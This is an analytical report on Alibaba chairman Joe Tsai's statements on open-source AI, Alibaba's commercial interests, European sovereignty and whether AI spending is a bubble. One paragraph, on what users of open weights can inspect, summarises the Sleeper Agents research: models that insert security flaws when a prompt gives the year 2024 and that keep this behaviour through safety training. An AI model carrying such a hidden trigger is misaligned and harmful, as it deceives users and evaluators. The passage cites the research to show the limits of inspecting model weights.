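# Joe Tsai's public statements on AI: open source, bubbles and the race between the United States and China

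## Who is Joe Tsai, and what does Alibaba stand to gain from his views?

Joe Tsai is a co-founder and the chairman of Alibaba Group, the Chinese company that runs the Taobao and Tmall online marketplaces, a large cloud-computing business and the Qwen family of AI models. Since February 2025 he has spoken often about the future of AI, mostly at events outside mainland China and to audiences of investors, officials and students. He argues that open and cheap models will win, that AI is a race between companies and should not be one between countries, and that shortages have pushed Chinese developers to innovate. Press reports described him as worried about a bubble in data-centre spending in March 2025 and untroubled in February 2026. Alibaba has money at stake in nearly all of these questions.

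### Career and role

Tsai grew up in Taiwan and moved to the United States at 13 to attend a boarding school in New Jersey. He earned a bachelor's degree from Yale in 1986 and a law degree there in 1990, according to a speaker's biography from the University of Hong Kong's business school. He then spent three years as a tax lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell in New York, worked as general counsel of a buyout firm, and spent four years in Asia as a private equity investor for Investor AB, the investment company of Sweden's Wallenberg family, according to Alibaba's biography, *Joe Tsai*. In 1999 he founded Alibaba with Jack Ma, a former English teacher, and 16 others.

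He started as chief operating officer and held the job for three months. In an interview published by Stanford GSB (2026), Tsai told students that Ma said he had "no clue how to do operations" and made him chief financial officer instead. He kept that post until 2013 and was executive vice chairman until September 2023. He has been chairman since then, but has never been chief executive.

For most of that time, Tsai's main work was raising money and negotiating the terms. An early investment from Goldman Sachs came through a friend of his who was a partner there. When Ma decided to launch Taobao to compete with eBay in the early 2000s, Tsai felt unable to judge the strategy, so he limited the possible loss by setting it up as a 50-50 joint venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank. He was also Alibaba's link to Western investors, which mattered a great deal by 2014, when the company listed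 its shares in New York.

Tsai brings the same habits to AI, reasoning about costs, customers and returns. At Stanford he called his account of Alibaba's computing software a "layman's way of thinking about it". He has decades of experience to draw on when he talks about markets, but much less when he makes predictions about the technology. The chief executive, Eddie Wu, rather than Tsai, runs Alibaba's AI work. In June 2026 Wu took direct charge of a new AI unit named Token Foundry, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba CEO Takes Direct Control of New AI Business Unit* (2026).

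### Some terms

An AI model of the kind Tsai discusses is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers, and inference runs the finished model each time someone makes a request. A developer pays to train a given model once, but inference costs grow with the number of users. The Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba released in 2024 ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the small ones need far less hardware for both training and inference.

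Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own machines, and usually adapt it with their own data. Tsai calls such models "open source", a looser use of the term than in ordinary software, because developers often withhold the training data and code. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests and pay for the answers.

Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, run cloud data centres on the largest scale and rent out computing to others. A full-stack AI company supplies computing infrastructure, models and applications together. Alibaba describes itself as one, and includes its own chips in the stack. In June 2026 Tsai said the company wants to own every layer because nobody can predict which one will end up earning the money, according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026).

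### The decision of 2023, and Qwen

Tsai became chairman at a bad time for Alibaba. Earlier in 2023, the company had announced a plan to split into six parts. In June, Alibaba (2023) announced that he and Wu would replace Daniel Zhang, who had held both top posts. By November, the two men had shelved the separate listing of the cloud arm, a decision Fortune (2023) called "a stunning about-face". *Tsai talks, Alibaba regroups around open-source AI* (2025) quotes Tsai as saying in June 2025 that the company he came back to had "kind of lost its direction".

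At Stanford, Tsai described the new strategy as three decisions and credited them to the management team. The team chose two businesses in which Alibaba had to be very good, e-commerce and cloud computing with AI. It gave those two the best people and the most capital. It then began selling the other businesses or keeping them from distracting managers. The cloud business had run on ordinary processors, and Alibaba bet that AI would shift demand to graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing in training and inference. Alibaba also kept some borderline businesses. Its food-delivery service had about 20 per cent of the market against a rival's 70, and investors wanted Alibaba to get rid of it, but Tsai argued for keeping it because riders who deliver a meal in 30 minutes could also deliver a phone or a suitcase.

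Alibaba has changed its name for the second business. It was "cloud computing" in Alibaba's *Letter from our Chairman and our CEO* (2024) and "AI + Cloud" in Alibaba's *Letter from our Chairman and our CEO* (2025). In a talk in Turin in October 2026, which Constantin (2026) reported for The Next Web in *Joe Tsai*, Tsai called it "full-stack" AI and dated the choice to 2023. According to 陈 (2026), who covered the talk for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *阿里巴巴蔡崇信最新发声：AI将变成隐性基础设施*, he also divided the company's history at 2023 into a "BC" and an "AD". Wu did name AI as a priority in his first letter to staff, which the South China Morning Post reported in September 2023, but some of Tsai's account is hindsight. He himself told the Stanford students that the layers of the AI business had grown from the bottom up, with "no grand design to begin with" and a little luck.

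Qwen is the layer most people outside China have heard of. Alibaba began developing transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2019, and by Tsai's account gave the work too few resources until ChatGPT appeared in 2022. It released its first open model, Qwen-7B, in August 2023. By February 2025 other developers had built more than 90,000 models on top of Alibaba's, according to *Joe Tsai on Alibaba’s AI Leadership* on Alizila, the company's news site. A year later Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) put the number above 200,000, with more than a billion downloads. In a recording published six weeks after that, Tsai's interviewer at Stanford mentioned 700 million downloads, presumably an older count.

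Downloads are a rough measure. One engineer or automated system can fetch the same model many times, and a download brings in no money. The figures are good evidence that developers all over the world download Qwen, but they don't reliably show how many people use it or what Alibaba earns from it.

### What the company gains

Alibaba gives models away and sells the computing that runs them. Tsai said in Dubai in February 2026 that "we're monetizing because people are training, developing and running inference" on Alibaba's infrastructure. A firm that downloads Qwen pays nothing for the model, but it needs servers to adapt and run it, which Alibaba rents out. If the firm chooses a closed American model instead, its money goes to that model's developer. Wider use of open models therefore expands the market for Alibaba's computing services.

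The link is looser than the company suggests. Qwen users don't have to rent from Alibaba, because the same file runs just as well on Amazon's machines or their own. This matters less in China, where Alibaba has about 40 per cent of the cloud market (the Stanford interviewer gave this figure, and Tsai did not dispute it). Alibaba is a small supplier in Europe, but even there a customer who leaves an American platform weakens a competitor. Caixin's *In AI Pitch, Alibaba Chairman Urges Europe to Look Beyond U.S. Tech* (2026) reports that Tsai told European companies in Paris to avoid depending too heavily on US platforms, with Qwen as one of the alternatives. That same week, Alibaba's cloud business announced data centres in France, its third European location after Germany and the United Kingdom.

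Alibaba's need for chips also gives it an interest in Tsai's views. The advanced chips it buys are scarce, partly because of US export controls, and it has been designing its own. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* reported that Wu presented a new one in September 2026. Alibaba benefits if customers come to believe that having the biggest model on the biggest cluster matters less than they thought. Tsai has been saying roughly this since early 2025.

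Tsai also has good reason to describe AI as a field for cooperation and to avoid offending either the Chinese or the American government. In late 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate on whose board Tsai sits, after Ma had publicly criticised the country's regulators. Several years of pressure on technology companies followed. When Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in February 2025, Tsai said the meeting had given Alibaba the confidence to invest and hire, according to NBC Bay Area's *People ‘underestimate' the importance of Chinese President Xi's entrepreneur meeting*. That September he told an American audience that the rules in China had become predictable, saying, "We know what the red lines are." The US government decides which chips Alibaba may buy, and much of the capital the company has sought since its New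 York listing belongs to American investors. Tsai himself owns two New York basketball teams, the Nets and the Liberty. Whether these interests shape what he says is a guess based on his position, since nobody has evidence of his motives.

He also has a personal stake. When he announced his divorce in August 2026, he said no sale of Alibaba shares was planned, according to TechNode's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai announces divorce, says no Alibaba share sale planned* (2026).

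Some of the coverage comes from organisations with ties to Tsai. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, Hong Kong's main English-language newspaper, and Tsai chairs its board. In February 2025 the paper published his *Rethinking AI development*, the first in his run of statements on AI, with a byline disclosing that he chairs both Alibaba and the newspaper. It also reports on his speeches. *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026) covered his June 2026 appearance in Paris as Alibaba's "biggest AI push yet". In Turin he was interviewed by James Anderson of Lingotto Innovation, an investment firm owned by Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company. Tsai sits on Exor's Partners Council. Such ties are ordinary for a man in his position, but they make hard questions less likely.

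Alibaba's interest in Tsai's views is a reason to check his arguments but not to reject them. A few of his remarks go against that interest, which makes them somewhat more credible. He has said that he does not claim China is ahead in model quality, and he volunteered at Stanford that Alibaba had underfunded its early work on models.

### What he said, and how good the record is

Tsai speaks for Alibaba even when he seems to be musing. A February 2025 press release, *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI Development* (Thailand4, 2025), presented his article and his talk in Dubai that month as "Alibaba's view". Much of what he has said since survives only in summaries, and their wording can matter. A February 2026 headline, *There is no AI bubble, Alibaba Group chairman says* (Khan, 2026), gave his claim without any condition. The organiser's release (World Governments Summit, 2026) reported the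 weaker claim that "there is no bubble if these models operate on the current path".

Transcripts are better, though they can contain errors. Speak AI's *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI’s Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty* is an unedited machine transcript from the All-In Summit, an American technology conference. It gives his name as "Joe Staten" and his description of AI as "a long meh", which Telecomlive's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says* gives as "a long marathon". FindTube's *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* is a machine transcript of the Paris session of June 2026.

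The record of his other statements is thin. Alibaba's (2025) account of his CNBC appearance is nearly all paraphrase. HKU Business School's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China's Economic Growth* (2025) does not quote him directly, though the school's *Edward K Y Chen Distinguished Lecture 2025* (2025) includes a video. The best source for his bubble warning at the HSBC summit is Wu and Li's Reuters report, *Alibaba says to restart hiring, sees signs of start of AI bubble*, since HSBC offers only video highlights. His Paris talk of June 2025 is known from press reports, including one by China Daily (2025).

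| Date | Occasion | Record | What it means for quoting him |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Article in the South China Morning Post | His own text, by Tsai | The wording can stand as his. |
| 13 February 2025 | World Governments Summit, Dubai | Company summary by Alizila | Only the few sentences in quotation marks are his. |
| 12 March 2025 | CNBC Converge Live, Singapore | Company summary by Alibaba; press report from NBC Bay Area | Direct quotations should come from the press report. |
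| 25 March 2025 | HSBC Global Investment Summit, Hong Kong | Press report by Wu and Li | The quotations are direct but short, and the questions are missing. |
| 11 June 2025 | VivaTech, Paris | Press reports, including China Daily | Single sentences are usable; the course of his argument is not. |
| September 2025 | All-In Summit, United States | Machine transcript from Speak AI | Any odd phrase needs checking against the recording. |
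| 5 November 2025 | University of Hong Kong | Organiser's summary by HKU Business School | It supports his ideas but none of his words. |
| 4 February 2026 | World Governments Summit, Dubai | Company summary by Alibaba; organiser's release; press report by Khan | The versions differ, so a quotation should keep its condition. |
| Published 20 March 2026 | Stanford Graduate School of Business | Lightly edited machine transcript from Stanford GSB | This is the best source for long answers, apart from small errors. |
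| 18 June 2026 | VivaTech, Paris | Company summary by Alibaba; press reports by Caixin and Ye; machine transcript from FindTube | The company chose the quotations in its summary, so the transcript is a useful check. |
| 7 October 2026 | Wave by Vento, Turin | Press reports by Constantin and 陈 | English wording should come from Constantin, because the other report is in Chinese. |

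## Why does he say that open and cheap models will win?

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small AI company in Hangzhou, where Alibaba is also based, released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 on reasoning tests. AI developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and a million tokens of R1's output cost $2.20, compared with $60 for o1. Three weeks later Tsai told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that DeepSeek had "taught us the value of open source" (Zhang, 2025, *DeepSeek Has Taught Us Value of Open Source*, Yicai). He added that if a company's only purpose was to develop a closed system, "the value of that endeavor is approaching zero".

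### What DeepSeek changed at Alibaba

Four months later, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, Tsai described how Alibaba had reacted to the news. According to TechNode, the company's engineers read DeepSeek's research papers and asked, "Holy cow, how come we have fallen behind?" The engineering leads cancelled the Chinese New Year holiday and told everyone to sleep in the office. Within a few weeks, Alibaba had launched what Tsai called "our version, which is the Qwen series of models", as quoted in The Star's *Alibaba staff worked through holiday after DeepSeek breakthrough*.

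That can't be quite right, because Alibaba had been releasing open Qwen models since August 2023. And its first answer to DeepSeek, Qwen2.5-Max, released on 29 January 2025, was a closed model. An open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, followed in March.

DeepSeek showed that an open model could come close to the best closed ones and draw worldwide attention, but it was not why Alibaba began giving its own models away. Alibaba also gained directly from its rival's openness, since its engineers could read how DeepSeek had built its model.

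### What DeepSeek's training cost

Much of DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness rests on one number. In the technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, DeepSeek (2024) counted 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 GPUs and assumed that each hour cost $2 to rent:

2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The main training run took 2.664 million hours, nearly all of the total. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000.

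DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million leaves out its earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, data and the further training that turned V3 into R1, so it covers only one successful run. Tsai's February 2025 article compared DeepSeek's low costs with the $60 billion to $80 billion a year that each company in "an exclusive club" put into computing. That spending buys data centres that last for years, train many models and serve the public, so the comparison makes the gap look far wider than it was. But DeepSeek's engineering gains were real, and because R1's weights were open, any company with the hardware could measure what it cost to run.

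### The argument

Tsai compared training a frontier model, one of the most capable models, to putting a child through 25 years of education. If AI is a contest to raise the smartest child, he said, only a handful of rich parents can hope for a Nobel Prize, and he asked, "what about the rest of us?"

Tsai argues that better engineering makes training cheaper, so more companies can afford to develop models. When some of them give their models away, everyone else can build on those models without training their own. Good uses then become scarcer than good models, and investment should shift toward those uses. In Dubai, he said he expected people to "start to shift away from putting hundreds of billions of dollars" into computing infrastructure and to put resources into applications.

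Many applications can run on small models. Tsai told his Paris audience in June 2026 that they could download Qwen to a notebook computer. Lin Junyang, who was leading Qwen's technical work, said at a Beijing summit in January 2026 that his team had built a model with 1.8 billion parameters for its own experiments. A colleague argued for releasing it because many students needed to finish their degrees and lacked the hardware for the 7-billion version. Lin said phone makers then asked for a model in between, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

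By March 2025 Tsai was arguing that the real contest was between open and closed models rather than between nations, according to Alibaba's summary of his remarks in Singapore.

The prediction about capital has failed so far. Spending on infrastructure rose steeply, and Alibaba itself pledged more than $53 billion over three years in the same month as his article. The claim about small models has held up much better. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison was running Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on his laptop.

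Tsai was wrong when he said in Paris in June 2026 that all the American players kept their models closed. OpenAI had released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, and Nvidia had released Nemotron 3 Super, so open models could win without the winners being Chinese. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely developers use open models, the two American models reached 17 to 20 times the adoption target for models of their size, while two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7, fell well short of theirs.

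### How a free model earns money

In Dubai in February 2026, Tsai said that companies that make only open models struggle to charge for something anyone can download. He said full-stack companies, including Alibaba and Google, can earn their money in another layer, as Alibaba does with its cloud, according to Alibaba. In Paris that June, he said of customers who run Qwen on their own machines, "We have to figure out how we charge for it, but we can't," according to FindTube's transcript.

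He also said that a Chinese company gives up less by releasing a model. Software subscriptions never fully caught on in China, and paying to send requests to a model on someone else's computers "has never been a primary business model", as Business Today quoted him. Lin had similarly said in January that the very heavy use of models for coding that American suppliers saw had not yet appeared in China, according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. In Turin in October, Tsai compared open models to a top university that admits students from everywhere and gives them financial aid, and called openness a philosophical choice by Chinese companies, 陈 reported. The commercial reason is more convincing than the philosophical one, since it can also explain why Alibaba keeps a model closed when it thinks customers will pay.

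Figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated open software, support his view that open models are hard to charge for. According to its *State of Open Source AI* report of July 2026, open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue. If both shares describe the same market, open models bring in about a twelfth as much money as closed ones for the same amount of use.

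The same figures are strong evidence against his remark that purely closed development was nearly worthless, because closed models take the other 96 per cent. Tsai has since partly conceded the point, saying in June 2026 that pure model companies "seem to accrue a lot of the value", though he doubted that this would last, Ye reported.

The full-stack answer may not favour openness at all. Google has a large cloud business and keeps Gemini, its best model, closed. A company with a cloud business can afford to give a model away, but that is no reason to give away its best one. Alibaba pointed to 34 per cent growth in cloud revenue in the September quarter of 2025, but that revenue includes customers who came for closed Qwen models or ordinary computing.

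### How close are open models to closed ones?

*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported in August that Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Shares of use are more informative than download counts, but they are also imperfect. Mozilla's analysis drew on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). These developers are comparing models, so they may choose open ones more often than most customers do. On the other hand, the data leaves out models that people run on their own machines.

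Mozilla put the average performance gap between the best open and closed models at 3 per cent. The price of running open models also fell by a factor of six to fifty in three years, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Tsai's case is strongest here, because a slightly weaker but much cheaper model is the sensible purchase for many ordinary jobs.

But a small average gap can matter a lot in long tasks. If one model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and another 92 per cent, and any mistake ruins the job, the better model will complete a 20-step job 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20) and the other only 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Mozilla's results as Carey reports them. Open models matched closed ones on coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but closed models still led on reasoning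 and on complex work that a model does by itself.

Businesses pay most for this kind of work. At the Beijing summit Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who came from OpenAI, gave the example of an engineer with ten tasks a day. The best model might get nine right, while a weaker one might get only five right and leave someone to find and fix the other five. He concluded that companies would pay only for the best model.

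Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, had a more basic doubt. He told the summit that some people thought Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but "our gap might still be widening", because most of the large American models are closed. Leading the rankings of open models doesn't mean much if those rankings include few of the strongest competitors. Tang's company gives models away, so he was speaking against his interest. Geopolitechs reports a milder version, in which he says only that the gap "may not have narrowed".

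Evidence since January has been more favourable to Chinese models. In July the computer scientist Yoav Artzi wrote in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that Chinese open models had apparently taken a major step towards closing the gap. In November Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in coding tests, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). The Qwen4-Max result supports Tsai's case for Chinese AI more than his case for openness, since the model is closed.

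Some companies prefer closed models for reasons that have little to do with test scores. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, lists deployment, support and governance. Cassandra Goh, chief executive of the software company Silverlake, asked at a conference in Kuala Lumpur who would help when an open model broke down. On the same panel, the investor Chan Yip Pang warned that the supplier of a closed model can raise its price or change how it behaves, and the customer has "no pushback". He advised companies to experiment with closed models and move to open ones when the bills grow, according to Ang (2025), in *China's focus on 'diffusion' and open-source may prove a better AI play*. If many firms do this, open models will win a lot of routine work, while closed ones keep the newest and highest-paying uses.

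### Which of its own models does Alibaba keep closed?

Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, but it has usually kept the largest closed. Its top line is called Max. The table's dates up to July 2026 come from noze's *Qwen3.8-Max*.

| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20 May 2026 | Closed |
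| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 19 July 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, after a short delay |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed, with smaller open versions promised |

Qwen3.8-Max is the exception. Alibaba announced that it would release the weights a week after the launch, a change of strategy for a line that had been closed until then, according to Yicai's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Alibaba returned to closed weights with Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives its price as $1.50 per million input tokens and contrasts it with earlier flagships whose weights were open. Qwen3.8-Max is the only earlier Max model with open weights.

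Safety may have played a part in Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max. The company added stronger safeguards to the model after several incidents raised fears about hackers using open-weight models, and Tencent and the Chinese start-up Moonshot took similar steps, according to *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg did not present safety as Alibaba's reason, and a wish to charge for its best product would explain the decision just as well.

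This doesn't contradict what Tsai literally said in 2025, which was aimed at companies that develop only closed models. But it weakens his description of a contest between open and closed models, because Alibaba offers both kinds.

### Can open models make Europe independent?

Tsai's claims about AI sovereignty grew stronger during 2026. In February he said governments could "claim ownership of the model" by running an open one on their own infrastructure. In June he called open source "one of the approaches" to "some degree of sovereignty", but said it was no panacea. Constantin reported that in Turin in October, Tsai called it "the only way to go" for Europe.

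Events had given him a receptive audience. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the US government cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's most powerful models on 12 June, which alarmed European politicians. Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90 per cent in June, though low prices were also attracting customers.

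Six days after the cut-off, an interviewer in Paris asked Tsai how Europe could trust China not to do the same. "You can't," he answered. He argued that no one should rely on a foreign government's promises, and that Europe, which depends on a single source, should at least add a second. His answer was candid, but he conceded more than he had to on one technical point, because neither Alibaba nor Beijing can switch off a file that is already on a European server. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has been testing Chinese open models on its own secure computers without asking the developers for special access.

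A supplier can still withhold the next version. A European company that built its services on Qwen3.8-Max could not download Qwen4-Max in November. It could keep the old model, wait for the smaller Qwen4 versions, move to another developer, or send its data to Alibaba and pay by the token. It would still have the old model, so it would be much better off than a customer cut off from Fable 5 overnight, but it would depend on Alibaba to release improvements.

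The largest models also need hardware that few organisations own. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they fill 1,200 gigabytes and need at least nine of Nvidia's H200 data-centre GPUs, which hold 141 gigabytes each. The 27-billion-parameter version needs about 14 gigabytes. Europe is short of its own computing capacity. The EU gets 70 per cent of its cloud services from outside suppliers, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to Nolan. Tsai acknowledged this problem in Turin, where he said that Europe needs to build the infrastructure to run open models and praised its new specialist cloud companies. Most of the chips in that infrastructure would still come from an American designer.

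"The only way" is too strong. A closed model that a European company developed and ran in Europe would also protect its customers from a foreign cut-off. Open models also don't have to come from China. Mistral, a French developer, released Large 4 the week of Tsai's talk and presented it as the strongest open-weight model from outside China. But Stanciuc also notes that a large German technology firm had just dropped Mistral for Chinese models.

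Max Junestrand, who runs the legal-software company Legora and also spoke at the Turin event, rejected the goal of software sovereignty. He called it "kind of an excuse" for companies too timid to compete globally (Constantin, 2026, *Legora's Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*). His objection is weaker for hospitals and government offices, which don't compete globally but lose a service when a foreign government cuts it off.

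### What can users inspect?

The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who shared the stage with Tsai in Dubai in February 2026, considerably overstated how transparent open models are when he said that they offer "total transparency into what's happening underneath the hood".

Someone who has the weights can run the model on a machine with no internet connection and be sure that no data leaves. They can also test the model as much as they like, record the intermediate numbers it computes, and know that it won't change unless they change it. This matters to banks and other regulated firms, and it supports Tsai's argument about privacy. He overstated the contrast when he said that users of closed models have "no idea" where their data goes, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. But the data still passes through the supplier's computers.

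The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them everything a model will do. Without the training data, users can't check what the developer taught the model or left out, and without the training code they can't repeat the process. A developer could even train a model to show certain behaviour only under particular conditions. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) demonstrated this with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have had no reason to suspect it.

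## Does he think AI investment is a bubble?

In March 2025 Tsai thought he could see a bubble beginning. In February 2026 he told an audience in Dubai that there was no bubble, as long as AI models kept improving as they had been. In the meantime, by his count, the largest American technology companies had roughly doubled their spending on data centres.

### The warning in Hong Kong

At HSBC's Global Investment Summit on 25 March 2025, Tsai said, "I start to see the beginning of some kind of bubble," according to The Edge Malaysia's *Alibaba’s Tsai warns of ‘bubble’ in AI data centre build-out* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's report. He said he got worried when people built data centres "on spec", before any customer had agreed to use them. He had noticed "funds coming out, to raise billions or millions of capital", and some projects were raising money without uptake agreements from customers.

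He also objected to the size of American budgets. He was "still astounded by the type of numbers" being discussed, such as the $500 billion that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to spend on Stargate, a data-centre project announced that January. "I don't think that's entirely necessary," he said. He said companies were "investing ahead of the demand that they are seeing today" because they expected much more demand later. Meyer (2025), in *Alibaba’s chair issues ‘bubble’ warning about U.S. AI investments*, reported that Tsai let his listeners judge whether that expectation was correct. Tsai immediately added that his worry didn't reduce Alibaba's excitement about AI.

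A month earlier Alibaba had pledged at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That was more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years, but about a tenth of the Stargate figure. Unlike a new fund, Alibaba had an established cloud business to fill its data centres, though it was also betting on future demand. Meyer heard "a hint of a taunt" in the warning, since cheap Chinese models had just made large American budgets look excessive.

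Some evidence at the time supported his worry. Analysts at TD Cowen had reported that Microsoft was cancelling data-centre projects, 200 megawatts' worth according to Data Center Dynamics (2025), although Microsoft stood by its plan to spend $80 billion that year.

### How building ahead of demand can produce a bubble

A large data centre takes a long time to build, so the builder has to guess how much computing customers will want when it opens. If a region will need 200 megawatts of new capacity in two years, and five developers each borrow money to build 100, each plan looks cautious because it would meet only half the demand. But together they build 500 megawatts, 300 more than the region needs. Rents fall, some developers can't repay their loans, and lenders become wary of sound projects too.

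A developer with a signed contract is much safer than a fund that has borrowed to put up an empty building. A company like Microsoft is also safer, because it can cover a mistake from its other profits.

AI investment could be a bubble even if the technology meets expectations. Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, said in January 2025 that AI "certainly will change the world", but that some people were confusing that with the investments succeeding. Meyer quotes him comparing the moment to 1998 or 1999, shortly before the dot-com crash.

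### What he said in Dubai

At the World Governments Summit in February 2026, Tsai again called the spending "astounding". Each of the big companies had increased its annual investment from $60–80 billion to $120–150 billion. He explained that "people still believe in the scaling law", the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing to build them. He expected much of the money to go into inference, because models answer hard questions better when they do more computation on each one. Models that produce images and video also need a lot of GPUs.

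Tsai thought these trends were unlikely to "reverse or veer off", and Khan reported him saying that in that sense "there is no bubble". The World Governments Summit's release included the condition that models stay on their current path, which fits this reasoning better than Khan's headline does.

But the condition is about technology, and AI investment could still be a bubble if models kept improving and using more chips while customers paid less than the chips cost. Tsai knew that the returns were not there. He said he would hate to be the chief financial officer of one of these companies, who has to explain the return on investment to shareholders, because "they can't do that".

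Palihapitiya, on the same panel, was harsher about the sales talk. He called agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, "the next vernacular that we've chosen to justify" another $200 billion or $300 billion of investment, according to *AI hype could cost billions with no return, warns top investor* (Al Qaydi, 2026). He also said the money might earn nothing even if AI succeeded. Business Today reported his argument that a model could work out the chemistry of a much better battery or a room-temperature superconductor, which would force investors to revalue the energy and chips they had paid for.

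Palihapitiya nevertheless rejected the word "bubble". *WGS 2026* (Dayanand, 2026) reports that he compared the spending to earlier infrastructure booms, which left lasting assets behind even when the early returns were unclear. That comparison should reassure governments more than investors, who can lose everything on a railway that stays in use for a century. It also fits AI only partly, because buildings and power lines last for decades but the chips inside the buildings go out of date within years.

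### Demand without present returns

In the interview at Stanford published that March, Tsai said that companies should judge future demand by what users and businesses will need, "as opposed to some philosophical pursuit of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle new tasks across all fields about as well as people can. He thought the pursuit of AGI was driving much of the current demand, and said that companies ultimately had to look at "what the market can bear", according to Stanford GSB.

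This is hard to reconcile with the confidence he expressed in Dubai. If developers are buying computing power to reach AGI rather than to serve paying users, part of today's demand will last only as long as investors keep funding them.

He was also asking for more patience with Alibaba's own spending than with other people's. He told the students that every layer of the business costs a great deal and that people always ask about the return, but "you're not going to focus today on ROI". Data centres, energy and equipment take so long to secure, he said, that "you just have to believe that there's going to be demand". That is a reasonable account of why companies build early, but it is close to the American thinking he had questioned in Hong Kong.

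By June 2026, Tsai was saying in Paris that Alibaba was "all in". According to Alibaba, he called China "very underinvested" in infrastructure and the AI supply chain and said its companies ought to spend more. Tencent has since done so. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that Tencent's capital spending rose more than sixfold in the September quarter, to 81.4 billion yuan.

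His remaining doubt was that pure model companies might not keep the value they were then collecting. A speaker at a conference in May had made a similar argument, according to a transcript from the Milken Institute (2026). The speaker thought that huge shortages justified high valuations for chip makers, but that AI labs had little power over prices because customers could choose among five Western labs and perhaps as many Chinese ones.

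If Tsai is right about model companies, cloud companies have a problem too. Model companies are among the biggest buyers of the capacity now under construction, and they can't pay for it if competition pushes their prices too low.

### Did he change his mind?

Tsai changed his mind about the size of the spending, but not necessarily about speculative builders. In Hong Kong he worried about developers and funds without customers, while in Dubai he was talking about hyperscalers and model companies. He could consider the latter's spending sensible and still think the speculative builders reckless, and he did not withdraw his earlier warning in Dubai.

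That explanation doesn't fit his remark about Stargate, because its backers included OpenAI, a model company, and Oracle, a large cloud company, the kinds of builder he defended a year later. In March 2025 he gave investment ahead of demand as a reason for doubt, but in February 2026 he used it to explain the spending: "People are investing, anticipating future demand."

He could have had good reasons to revise his view, since models had since improved a lot and needed more computing for each answer. The new view also suits Alibaba better, because its chairman would struggle to ask shareholders to pay for data centres while calling them a bubble.

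### The $50 trillion market

Tsai argues for going all in because he thinks the potential market for AI is very large. According to Alibaba, he said in Singapore in March 2025 that if AI enhanced just 20 per cent of global labour, the total addressable market would be $10 trillion. In Paris in June 2026, he said that world output was more than $100 trillion a year, that at least half of it came from human productivity and intelligence, and that this $50 trillion was the market for AI.

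The two figures appear to have the same base:

$10 trillion ÷ 0.20 = $50 trillion

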